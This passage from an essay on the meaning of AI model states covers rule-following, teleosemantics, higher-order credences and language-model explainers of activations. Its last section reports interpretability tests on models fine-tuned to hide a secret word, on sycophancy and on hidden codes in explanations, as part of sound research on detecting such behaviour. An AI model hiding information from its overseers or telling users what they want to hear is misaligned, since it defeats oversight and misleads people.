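| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

If dispositions fix meaning, the Llama model's representations mean the function it actually computes, which mostly agrees with addition up to 15 digits and hardly ever after that. None of its answers would then be mistakes. One could instead count only dispositions in normal conditions, as the philosopher Jared Warren does for people when he excludes drunkenness and exhaustion. For the Llama model, we could exclude numbers longer than 15 digits, but its answers to the remaining sums fit addition no better than they fit a function that departs from addition at 16 digits.

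Barman and colleagues acknowledge that the collapse may be partly due to how the models represent long numerals. When they added position markers to help another small model line up the digits, its accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer than those it was trained on rose from 0% to 34%. The models are also far smaller than the best current ones. In a different test, they gave the larger Qwen3-32B a procedure for adding digit by digit and asked it to write out every step. With five-digit numbers, it got 90 of 100 sums right but carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. So a right answer doesn't show that a model followed the rule it was given.

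### Functions fixed by selection or training

A theory can allow for error by appealing to what a state is for rather than what it does. A damaged pineal gland may secrete no melatonin, but that is still its function. Teleosemantic theories derive content from such functions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains. On most versions, a thing's function is what earlier things of its type did that led natural selection to preserve them. Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, so it misrepresents when it occurs without that thing.

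Functions can come from sources other than evolution. Dretske also allowed conditioning to create them, and David Papineau allowed learning to. Justin Garson argues that selection can consist in keeping some things and discarding others, without copying. This might cover network training. The Llama model's outputs could then have the function of giving sums, and its answers to 16-digit problems could be errors. But training rewarded only sums of up to 15 digits, so "give the sum" and "give the sum up to 15 digits" are equally good descriptions of what it rewarded.

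The standard example of this difficulty is a frog that snaps at passing flies when its brain enters a certain state. In its ancestors' environment, flies were food and were also small, dark, moving things, so we can explain how the state helped those ancestors survive by saying that it represented flies, food, or small, dark, moving things. Which description we choose affects what counts as a mistake.

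| If the state means | Frog snaps at an edible beetle | Frog snaps at an air-gun pellet |
|---|---|---|
| fly | mistake | mistake |
| food | correct | mistake |
| small, dark, moving thing | correct | correct |

Neander describes the same problem in toads, which neuroscientists have studied in detail. Certain cells fire rapidly when something elongated moves along its own length, as a worm does, and this leads the toad to attack. A strip of cardboard moved this way also makes them fire. The toad has misrepresented the cardboard if the firing means "food", but not if it means "worm-like thing". More experiments on the cells would not settle which it means, because everyone already agrees on what makes them fire.

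Developers have a network's training data and the formula that scored its outputs, so they know far more about its training than biologists know about the ancestors of frogs. But even a complete record doesn't help choose between candidate contents that always occurred together. A simplicity prior doesn't help either, because which description is shortest again depends on the vocabulary. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve this problem and says the problem played a leading role in convincing philosophers that the whole project might fail.

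### Following a rule without interpreting it

Wittgenstein himself responded by denying that every rule needs an interpretation. He writes that there is "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that people show this grasp when they follow or break the rule in actual cases. He suggests using "interpretation" only for replacing one expression of a rule with another. A walker who comes to a signpost normally just goes the way it points, without replacing it with anything. Training explains why the walker does this, but it counts as following the signpost only if there is also a custom of using signposts.

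John McDowell thinks this dissolves the sceptic's problem, which in his view arises only if we assume that whatever is in Jones's mind needs interpreting before it can determine what she should do. On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein instead accepts that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic demanded, and describes when people may say that Jones means addition. They may say it if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes aren't bizarre. The practice is useful because someone who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts in the usual way. Boghossian objects that if there are no facts about following rules, there are none about whether people follow this rule for saying what Jones means.

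Units in a network also respond to one another's activations without first interpreting them. But that is only the causal half of Wittgenstein's account. Barman and colleagues point out that an ongoing practice of correction holds a speaker to a rule, while a model under test is only scored against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements.

M's outputs could be part of a practice. If engineers bet on them as probabilities and retrain M when the bets go badly, they have a custom of using those outputs, and no further model is needed to interpret 0.8. The regress then stops at M. The same isn't true of N's hidden units, because nobody uses them as signs or corrects mistakes in their use. People correct N's final answers, and training then adjusts the hidden units in every layer, but only for their effect on those answers. Many different readings of a unit are compatible with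 the same effect.

### Content as a gloss

In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan argues that no version of information-based or teleological semantics picks out content as precise as people take mental content to be. She concludes that we should stop looking for the one true content. In *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she treats content as a gloss, an informal description that researchers add for a purpose. To say that a group of neurons adds, for example, we pair its physical states with numbers. In her view, the pairing is justified if it captures how the states cause one another, and there is little point in asking whether the states really represent those numbers.

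On this view, the three readings of the frog are compatible. Egan would choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain how it survives, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works. A probability of 0.8 for "fly" could then mean only that "fly" will probably serve the purpose at hand. That may be all an engineer wants for the AND/OR gate. It helps less with the rational and the perverse tea drinker, because an AI system that is supposed to give people what they want has one purpose, and both readings are proposed for that purpose.

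Against the proposal, *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues that content is a real part of the explanation in some parts of neuroscience. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that treating content as a gloss is in tension with treating the states that carry it as real. That tension would be acute for networks, where the choice of alignment map determines which patterns of activation count as a single state.

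Neander's objection goes back to the regress. If the right gloss depends on a researcher's explanatory aims, those aims must have content, because an aim to explain vision differs from an aim to explain how geese fly. Either that content is real, and we need an account of it, or it is another gloss that depends on further aims. Neander allows that one could treat content as a gloss for parts of the brain and as real for whole people, but one would then need a theory of content for people. Interpretability researchers can take a similar position by treating the network's content as a gloss and their own as real. They can't do this if they let M choose the gloss, because the choice would then depend on M's aims, and calling some state of M an aim already interprets it.

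## Probabilities over probabilities, and credence where there may be no fact

The regress in Kripke's problem comes from asking what a model's output means. Another regress can start even if everyone agrees that 0.8 stands for the probability of AND. Suppose an analyst can't decide whether a gate should have a prior of 0.8 or 0.4 for AND. She could assign probabilities to these two priors, say 0.75 and 0.25. But someone can ask why she chose those numbers, and if she answers with a probability for each possible choice, they can ask the same question about those probabilities.

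### Averaging the priors

For a single gate, the extra level changes nothing, because the two priors average to a single number:

P(AND) = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

An analyst who started with 0.7 would make the same bets on this gate and respond the same way to any evidence about it. In general, if prior k has weight wₖ and gives AND the probability pₖ, the two levels are equivalent to the single prior Σ wₖpₖ. A third level would supply the weights by averaging, so it would also reduce to one number.

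The levels are more useful when there are several gates. Suppose the proportion of AND gates in a bin is either 0.8 or 0.4, and the analyst draws a gate reliably labelled "AND". That label is twice as likely if the proportion is 0.8 as if it is 0.4, so the weight on 0.8 rises from 0.75 to 0.86, and the probability that the next gate is AND rises from 0.70 to 0.74. Voltages from an unlabelled gate are equally likely under both proportions, so they don't change the weights. Even here, second-order probabilities (probabilities of probabilities) are only a convenience. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, credit Judea Pearl with observing that one can always replace them with ordinary probabilities over a larger set of possibilities.

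### Savage's endless hierarchy

The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that anyone who accepts second-order probabilities must accept an endless hierarchy of them, which he thought "very difficult to interpret". I. J. Good, a statistician who used such hierarchies, agreed that the probabilities become vaguer at each level but hoped that the vagueness would also matter less. The example supports him, because if the analyst lowers the weight on 0.8 from 0.75 to 0.65, the probability of AND falls only from 0.70 to 0.66.

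The philosopher Brian Skyrms defended second-order probabilities against the charge that they are meaningless. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that a probability expresses a person's attitude and is neither true nor false, which seems to leave nothing for a second-order probability to be about. Skyrms replied that whether a person has a certain degree of belief is a matter of fact, as de Finetti accepted, and that people can have degrees of belief about that fact. This makes the hierarchy meaningful, but its upper levels are then about people's opinions and don't imply that one of the priors is correct.

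Skyrms also answered an argument by David Miller that second-order probabilities lead to absurdity. It seems reasonable that the second-order probability of a claim, given that its first-order probability is v, should also be v. A claim with a probability of 1/2 has the same probability as its negation, so Miller replaced v with "the probability of the negation" and derived that every claim has a probability of 1/2. Skyrms pointed out that v has to be a fixed number, whereas the probability of the negation can vary. In *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, Skyrms (2006) later approached higher-order degrees of belief by asking what makes a person's beliefs coherent over time.

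### An infinite chain with a definite value

David Hume thought an endless series of doubts would destroy any probability. If we are 90% sure of a claim, but only 90% sure of that judgement, and so on, it seems we should keep multiplying by 0.9. After ten steps only 0.35 would remain, and eventually nothing. Atkinson and Peijnenburg explain that Hume was mistaken because he left out the chance that a claim is true even though the reason for it is false.

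Let A₀ be "this gate computes AND", A₁ "the prior that favours AND is well founded", A₂ "the method that recommended this prior is reliable", and so on without end. Suppose each claim has a probability of 0.9 if the next one is true and 0.2 if the next one is false. Then

P(A₀) = 0.9 P(A₁) + 0.2 [1 − P(A₁)] = 0.2 + 0.7 P(A₁).

The same equation relates A₁ to A₂, and so on. Substituting each equation into the previous one gives

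P(A₀) = 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.7² × 0.2 + … + 0.7ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.2 + 0.7ⁿ P(Aₙ).

As n grows, the last term shrinks to zero and the others add up to 0.2/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.67. The probability of AND therefore has a definite value, although the chain has no starting point. If the analyst stops after n steps, the value depends on what she assumes about Aₙ, but this assumption soon makes little difference as n grows.

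| Steps | P(A₀) if the last claim is certainly false | P(A₀) if the last claim is certainly true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.666 | 0.667 |

Each step multiplies the last claim's influence by 0.7, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2, so after ten steps that claim can contribute at most 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations". In the analyst's two-level example, the corresponding difference was 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so changing the weights by 0.1 changed the result by only 0.04.

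In this chain, each claim gives a reason for the one before it, whereas each level of Savage's hierarchy gives the probability of the level below. Atkinson and Peijnenburg prove that the two have the same mathematical form, and they illustrate the hierarchy with machines that make biased coins. With the numbers used here, one machine's coins land heads 90% of the time and another's 20% of the time. Suppose an assistant fills a pile with coins from both machines, and the share from the first machine equals the chance of heads for a coin from a third machine. If that chance is 0.9, a coin drawn from the pile lands heads with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.83. As more levels of machines are added in the same way, the chance of heads falls towards 0.67.

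The philosopher Nicholas Rescher objected that if all we have is a probability of 0.9 that the probability is 0.9, and so on forever, we know effectively nothing about the original claim. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that Rescher left out the probability of each claim when the next one is false. If that probability is 0.3, the original claim has a probability of 0.75.

The starting point's influence doesn't fade completely if the two conditional probabilities approach 1 and 0 quickly enough along the chain. In the extreme case, where each claim is true exactly when the next one is, the starting point determines the probability of every claim. A chain of claims is also simpler than Müller's random walk, which moved among infinitely many computers and never settled into a stable distribution.

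### Where the conditional probabilities come from

Someone who favours OR can also build a chain. With conditional probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 at every step, the probability of AND is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. Both chains are mathematically sound, so the choice between 0.67 and 0.33 depends only on which conditional probabilities are right.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply to this objection that nobody may choose the conditional probabilities at will, because they have to come from experience. If someone questions one of these probabilities, it becomes a claim that needs its own chain of reasons, and the foundations also fade in the resulting network. They don't try to explain how experience supplies these probabilities, and they say that they are not answering the sceptic.

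With the chain, the analyst no longer needs a justified first prior, but she must justify two numbers at every step. For gates from a factory, experience might supply these numbers, since records could show how often a given method of choosing priors had led to the right reading. No such records exist for a unit in the middle of a network.

### When opinions merge

Savage defended personal priors differently, arguing that shared evidence eventually makes them irrelevant. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* explains that under suitable conditions, investigators who start with different priors can be practically certain that the evidence will lead them all to the true hypothesis.

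David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a very general result of this kind in 1962. Consider two people with priors P and Q who see the same endless stream of evidence and update by Bayes' rule. We can measure their disagreement by the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

d(P, Q) = sup |P(E) − Q(E)|,

where sup, the least upper bound, runs over all events E. The theorem requires Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that any event with a probability of 0 under P also has a probability of 0 under Q. Then, with probability 1 according to Q, the disagreement shrinks to zero. If the condition holds in both directions, the conclusion holds under both people's probabilities, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains.

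Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair, and another is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. They will never agree, because each gives a probability of 0 to the long-run frequency that the other expects. If each instead allows a 1% chance that the other is right, then 600 heads in 1,000 tosses will make both more than 99.99% sure that the coin is biased. But the general theorem doesn't establish how long agreement will take, and "with probability 1" means only that people should expect agreement given their own probabilities.

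The theorem also places a condition on the evidence, which Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, describe informally as the requirement that information "eventually captures all propositions of interest". Coin tosses eventually settle every question about the sequence of heads and tails, but voltages never settle whether the gate computes AND. If one analyst gives AND a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, they meet the condition of absolute continuity, because neither rules out anything the other considers possible, but they stay 0.6 apart however many voltages they measure. The theorem guarantees agreement only about the voltages, which they agreed on from the start.

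Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a related theorem in 1982 for claims in a formal language. It assumes that for any two ways the world could be, some piece of evidence would be true in one and false in the other. Under that assumption, as evidence accumulates, a person's probability for any claim in the language almost certainly approaches 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The assumption fails for the gate, because its voltages would be the same whether it computes AND or OR.

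A more recent version, Vovk's *Convergence of opinions* (2023), proves that when two forecasters keep issuing probabilities for the whole future, either the evidence discredits at least one of them or their forecasts converge. An analyst who favours AND and one who favours OR issue identical forecasts of the voltages, so their forecasts have already converged, and any evidence that discredits one also discredits the other.

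### Objective, subjective and imprecise priors

If evidence can't remove the differences between priors, it matters what a prior is supposed to be. Hosni (2016) notes that de Finetti and the physicist E. T. Jaynes, two of the best-known Bayesians, held radically different views.

Jaynes was an objective Bayesian, so he held that people with the same information should have the same prior. Nothing in the voltages favours either labelling, so an objective Bayesian would give AND a probability of 0.5. But this answer depends on the list of candidates, and the voltages don't determine which list is right. If the list also includes the negations of AND and OR, the same reasoning gives AND a probability of 0.25.

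For a subjective Bayesian such as de Finetti, a prior only has to be consistent with the person's other degrees of belief. One analyst may report 0.8 and another 0.2 without either making a mistake. We can learn from their reports what each analyst believes and how they would bet, but the reports don't measure the gate.

Other philosophers think that a single number is often too precise. According to Lassiter (2019), in *Representing credal imprecision*, they complain that the standard theory forces people to adopt arbitrary priors. They propose to represent an opinion by a set of probabilities instead. An analyst could then report that the probability of AND is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. For ordinary questions, evidence can narrow such a range. Stewart and Nielsen describe a theorem by Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld about sets of all the mixtures of a finite number of priors. If these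 priors agree about which events have a probability of 0, the entire set merges as evidence accumulates.

For the gate, the range stays at 0.2 to 0.8 whatever the voltmeter shows. This range reflects the analyst's ignorance better than a single number would, but she still has to explain why it stops at 0.2 and not 0.1. A range from 0 to 1 would need no such explanation, but it would give no information about the gate.

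Lassiter connects this debate with hierarchical models, whose several levels of probabilities can represent part of what the single number leaves out. Someone who knows that half the gates in a bin are AND gates and someone who doesn't know the proportion may both give the next gate a probability of 0.5 of being an AND gate. After drawing several gates labelled "AND", only the second person would change this number. An analyst with one unlabelled gate will never see the kind of evidence that would lead these two people to different probabilities.

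### Buying a gate when no fact decides what it computes

So far, the analyst could assume that one reading is correct. If Fresco and colleagues are right that nothing favours one labelling of an isolated gate over the other, it is unclear what credence she should have in "this gate computes AND".

Philosophers often test a credence by asking which bets it would justify. An ordinary bet on what a gate computes would need a referee, so it would become a bet on the referee's decision. Suppose instead that a collector who cares only about what a gate computes can buy one for $4. She knows all the voltages, and for simplicity the only candidates are AND and OR. The gate is worth $10 to her if it computes AND and nothing if it computes OR, so she would gain $6 or lose $4 by buying it.

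#### Treating it as ordinary uncertainty

The collector could treat the question like any other whose answer she doesn't know. With a credence of 0.5 in AND, her expected gain is 0.5 × $6 − 0.5 × $4 = $1, so she should buy. With a credence of 0.2, her expected loss is $2, so she should refuse.

The obvious objection is that if there is no fact, she has nothing to be uncertain about. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field (2000) insists on the difference between a fact that nobody can discover and the absence of a fact. The physicists Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but they had a real scientific dispute about whether there was a fact to verify.

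Timothy Williamson is the main proponent of an argument that there is always a fact. For the gate, its first premise is that the gate either computes AND or doesn't. If it does, it is a fact that it does, and if it doesn't, it is a fact that it doesn't. There is a fact in either case, even if nobody can ever know it, so ordinary credences are appropriate. Field accepts the first premise but denies that "the gate computes AND" implies "it is a determinate fact that the gate computes AND". He finds it unbelievable that every vague question has a hidden answer.

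#### Giving low credence to both readings

Field takes an example from Robert Brandom that closely resembles the gate. Suppose an isolated community discovers the two square roots of −1, which we call i and −i, and gives them its own names. Exchanging i and −i throughout a mathematical sentence never changes whether it is true, so nothing the community does with its names could show which name means i. Field concludes that there is no fact about this, just as there may be none about which voltage means 1.

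He proposes that a person's credence in a claim should be the probability that the claim is determinately true:

Q(A) = P(A is determinately true).

Here Q is the person's actual credence, and P is only used to calculate it. If the collector is certain that there is no fact about what the gate computes, her credence that it computes AND is 0, and so is her credence that it doesn't. Her credence that it either does or doesn't is still 1, because that is a truth of logic.

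She may be less certain, and think there is a 30% chance that a designer meant the gate to compute AND, a 10% chance that one meant it to compute OR, and a 60% chance that nothing settles the matter. Her credences in AND and in its negation are then 0.3 and 0.1, and the missing 0.6 is how likely she thinks it is that there is no fact. If she values the gate at $10 times her credence in AND, she should pay at most $3 for it, or nothing if she is certain that there is no fact. In both cases, she refuses to buy it for $4.

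This policy seems to waste money. Suppose she can also buy, for another $4, something that is worth $10 to her exactly when the gate does not compute AND. She would refuse each offer by itself, although the two together cost $8 and are worth $10 on either reading. A defender of Field can answer that the buyer can accept both offers as a package, because she is certain that the gate either computes AND or doesn't. But she then has to give up the usual assumption that a package is worth the sum of its parts.

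Another oddity, which Field himself discusses, is that "the gate computes AND" and "the gate determinately computes AND" always receive the same credence, although the second claim is stronger. He replies that their negations can receive different credences. If the collector is certain that there is no fact, she gives a credence of 0 to "the gate doesn't compute AND" but 1 to "the gate doesn't determinately compute AND".

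Field's credences can look like a range of priors in disguise. If the probability of AND can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the lowest values for AND and for its negation are both 0.2, and they also add up to less than 1. Field answers that these lowest values leave out important information about the set of priors, and that they don't generally obey the same laws as his credences. One of those laws is

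Q(A or B) ≥ Q(A) + Q(B) − Q(A and B).

#### Choosing a labelling

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) begins with a case in which Alpha is about to enter a machine, and it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out will be Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself and can give up a party now to make that person rich. He should give up the party if he will be that person and enjoy it if he won't.

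Williams uses "sharpening" for each acceptable way of settling what the facts leave open. The gate has two sharpenings, one for each labelling. The collector should be certain that the gate computes AND on one, and certain that it doesn't on the other. Williams represents her state of mind by both opinions together. Her credence is neither 0.5 nor a range that includes it, because being half sure isn't reasonable on either labelling.

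The two labellings lead to different advice. In the last two rows of the table, the dealer offers her 50 cents to wait five minutes before deciding.

| Choice | Gain if high means 1 (AND) | Gain if high means 0 (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy now | $6.00 | −$4.00 |
| Refuse now | $0 | $0 |
| Wait, then choose at random | $3.50 | −$1.50 |
| Wait, then do what is best on this labelling | $6.50 | $0.50 |

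Without the offer to wait, buying is best on one labelling and refusing on the other. A rule called Caprice permits any choice that is best on at least one sharpening, so she may do either. Williams adds a second rule, Randomize, under which she should choose at random, giving each option a chance equal to the share of sharpenings that favour it. Over many repetitions, she would buy the gate about half the time. Isaac Levi, who used sets of probabilities for ordinary uncertainty, would instead have her compare the worst cases and refuse, because buying could lose her $4.

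One objection is that Caprice permits a sure loss. Suppose she buys the gate, and the dealer then offers to buy it back for $2. If high means 0, the gate is worthless to her and she should accept. Caprice permits each choice, but after making both she has lost $2 on either labelling. If she randomized separately each time, she would take this loss in a quarter of cases. Williams replies that each choice should eliminate the sharpenings on which it was not best. Once she has bought the gate, only the AND labelling remains, so she has to keep it.

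On this reply, what she may do now depends on what she did earlier. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* rejects any rule of rationality that essentially concerns more than one time, and proposes alternatives to Williams's theory.

The offer to wait comes from an objection by Adam Elga. If she knows that she will choose at random later, waiting is worse than buying now on the AND labelling and worse than refusing now on the OR labelling. Caprice forbids waiting because it isn't best on either labelling. Yet waiting seems obviously sensible, since she would get an extra 50 cents and could still do whatever she would have done now.

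In the most ambitious of several replies Williams considers, choosing under indeterminacy means making up one's mind, so the collector really comes to believe one of the readings when she acts. She also assumes that she will act rationally later, so on the AND labelling she expects to buy after waiting, and on the OR labelling she expects to refuse. The last row of the table then applies, and waiting is best on both labellings. The drawback is that she forms a belief she knows to be arbitrary.

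The reply also has a strange consequence. Suppose the dealer offers her 50 cents to let a coin decide immediately. Tossing a coin isn't making up one's mind, so the gains are those in the third row, and she has to refuse. Yet she may wait and choose at random herself, even if the chances of each outcome are the same as with the coin. Williams finds this intriguing and puzzling but sees no argument that it is wrong.

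Randomize also brings back the problem of choosing a prior. With two labellings, the collector buys half the time. If the negations of AND and OR are also acceptable readings, only one sharpening in four favours buying, so she buys a quarter of the time. If there are infinitely many sharpenings, Williams needs a measure to weight them. These weights determine how often she acts on a reading rather than how strongly she believes it, but they still need justifying.

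An engineer can make the gate compute AND by deciding that high means 1 and building the rest of the machine to treat it that way. But an analyst who decides how to read a hidden unit in a finished network changes nothing around the unit, and the next analyst is free to choose the other reading.

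## Language models that describe another model's activations

Interpreting hidden units by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use a language model to do it. This model, the explainer, receives information from inside another model, the target, and describes what the target represents. The explainer acts as the assigning function because it makes some descriptions more probable than others.

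### One explanation per neuron

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 in a three-step method to explain every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2.

1. GPT-4 receives passages of text together with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word). It writes a short explanation, such as "words about films".
2. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
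3. The researchers compare the predictions with the real activations. A closer match gives a higher score.

OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than people's. Even a high score shows only that the explanation predicts when the neuron is active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) therefore also tests whether the concept in the explanation affects the model's behaviour through that neuron.

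### Questions with known answers

Later explainers take activation vectors directly as input. In 2024, Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, which trains an explainer on questions with known answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the method. A language model writes a prompt that gives the target model some attribute, for instance by telling it to talk like a pirate. The language model also writes a question and answer about that attribute. Researchers run the target on the prompt, record its activations, and train the explainer to answer the question from the activations.

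Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added two kinds of training: yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded activations. In total, they used about a million examples. To show an activation v to the oracle, they put a placeholder in its prompt and changed the placeholder's own activation h after the second layer:

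h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h, so the added vector is as long as the one already there. The remaining layers process the result like any other activation, and the oracle writes its answer.

One test used target models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, although its training data included no activations from fine-tuned models. But the oracle often guesses when it has little evidence, because nobody trained it to express uncertainty.

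### Reconstructing an activation from its description

LatentQA needs examples for which researchers already know something about what the activations encode. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training two models together.

1. The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target, receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation z.
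2. The reconstructor, a copy of the target's earlier layers, receives only z and produces a vector AR(z).
3. The error is the squared distance ‖h − AR(z)‖². Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error and rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to small errors.

Before reconstruction training, both models learn from summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5. Training on the summaries alone lets the pair account for 30% to 40% of the variance in activations, and reconstruction training raises this to between 60% and 80%.

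A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the words have their usual meanings. If the verbalizer swapped "mouse" and "rabbit" and the reconstructor did the same, every activation would lead to the same reconstruction, so the error would be unchanged. "Rabbit" keeps its usual meaning because both models begin with ordinary English and training penalises the verbalizer for moving far from its starting point. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the initial summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

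They also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering them and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on what the words ordinarily mean.

### The explainer's output as a posterior

The penalty lets us write the verbalizer's output as a posterior. Let π₀(z) be the probability of explanation z at the starting point and r(z) its reward. Training maximises

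E[r(z)] − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where E is the average over explanations from the current verbalizer π, KL measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that the best possible verbalizer is

π*(z) = π₀(z) × exp(r(z)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives with β included, rewrites the quantity being maximised as β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*). The first term is constant and the divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π*.

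If the reward is minus the squared reconstruction error, exp(r(z)/β) is proportional to the likelihood of h when activations have a bell-shaped distribution around AR(z). The result is Bayes' rule:

P(sentence | activation) ∝ P(activation | sentence) × P(sentence).

With β = 0.01, lowering a sentence's error by 0.02 multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4.

Real training only approximates this optimum. The starting verbalizer has also already learned something about reading activations, so π₀ is not purely a prior over sentences. Oracles get their prior from their training examples and from what the underlying language model learned earlier.

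Suppose a target model has learned from a fictional biography that Maria Silva is Norwegian. An explainer model reads the target's activation after "My name is Maria Silva" and has to name her country. From the name alone, the explainer would give Brazil a probability of 0.60, Portugal 0.35 and Norway 0.05.

| How much more probable the activation is under Norway than under either rival | Brazil | Portugal | Norway |
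|---|---|---|---|
| Equally probable | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 1.5 times | 59% | 34% | 7% |
| 100 times | 10% | 6% | 84% |

In the first two rows, the explainer will usually write "This person is from Brazil", as fluently as it would if the activation indicated Brazil. Norway becomes the most likely answer only when the activation is more than 12 times as probable under Norway as under Brazil.

A prior can also hide information that the explainer has picked up. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that some oracles answer "No" to almost any yes-or-no question. On a test for sycophancy, meaning telling users what they want to hear, one oracle was right only 50% of the time. Yet when a sycophantic case and a non-sycophantic case were picked at random, the oracle's odds of answering "Yes" were higher for the sycophantic one 83% of the time.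 The activations had shifted the odds, but usually not enough to change the answer.

Asking an explainer the same question repeatedly helps in some cases. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues found that a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Agreement is informative on this task because an explainer is unlikely to produce a particular secret word repeatedly without evidence. In the Maria Silva example, a strong enough prior for Brazil would make all ten samples agree on the wrong country.

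An activation oracle's stated confidence can be misleading. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B stated higher confidence, on average, when it was wrong than when it was right. The probabilities it assigned to five fixed confidence labels were more informative.

### Testing for echoes

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether explainers report anything beyond the input text and their own knowledge. The first test uses a benchmark from earlier work, which asks for facts such as a country's currency. An explainer trained on LatentQA data got 64% right from the activations of a Llama model. The original Llama model also got 64% right when it saw only the text and the question. With a Ministral model, the scores were 61% from the activations and 68%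 from the text alone.

The explainer could even be recovering the text from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to recover the text, then had a language model answer the questions from the recovered text. The language model roughly matched the explainer on most of the questions.

They then trained targets on biographies of fictional people, which gave the targets knowledge the explainer lacked. The explainer had to name each person's country.

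| Biographies the target learned | Explainer with activations | Model with text only |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit the person's name | 72% | 36% |
| The same details, shuffled among people | 3% | 2% |
| Invented names and details | 0% | 0% |

With the shuffled biographies, the explainer's answers matched the original details more often than they matched the details the target had learned. As in the Maria Silva example, this is the expected result when an activation carries little information.

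In another experiment, both models learned invented biographies, and the explainer's accuracy averaged 24% across six kinds of detail. When only the explainer had learned the biographies, its accuracy averaged 27%, although the target had no information about them. Each kind of detail had at most ten possible values, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. But the explainer could only have learned those values from its own training.

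More varied training seems to help. Karvonen and colleagues made their own set of shuffled biographies, and their oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with 5% for untrained models. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. But *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made up details when pressed for them.

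A better control is to change the target model while keeping the text and the explainer the same. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with four base models, each fine-tuned into three versions that conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". The secret word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of the positions tested. Because the three versions of a model had the same text and explainer, the prior in Bayes' rule was fixed, so the different answers came from a change in the likelihood.

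In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from each fine-tuned model's. Explanations of the difference revealed the secret word for most of the models they tested.

Explainers can also bring out information in the text that the target can't report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's historical period and an essayist's native language. It did better with explanations of its own activations than with the text for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the questions. Claude Opus 4.8 did even better, by a wide margin, from the text alone, so a stronger reader may not need the explanations.

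Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations were right about a text's theme more often than about its details. For a text on Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. We would expect such errors if the activation determines the theme and the language prior fills in the rest. Removing true claims from an explanation harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to check individual claims reliably.

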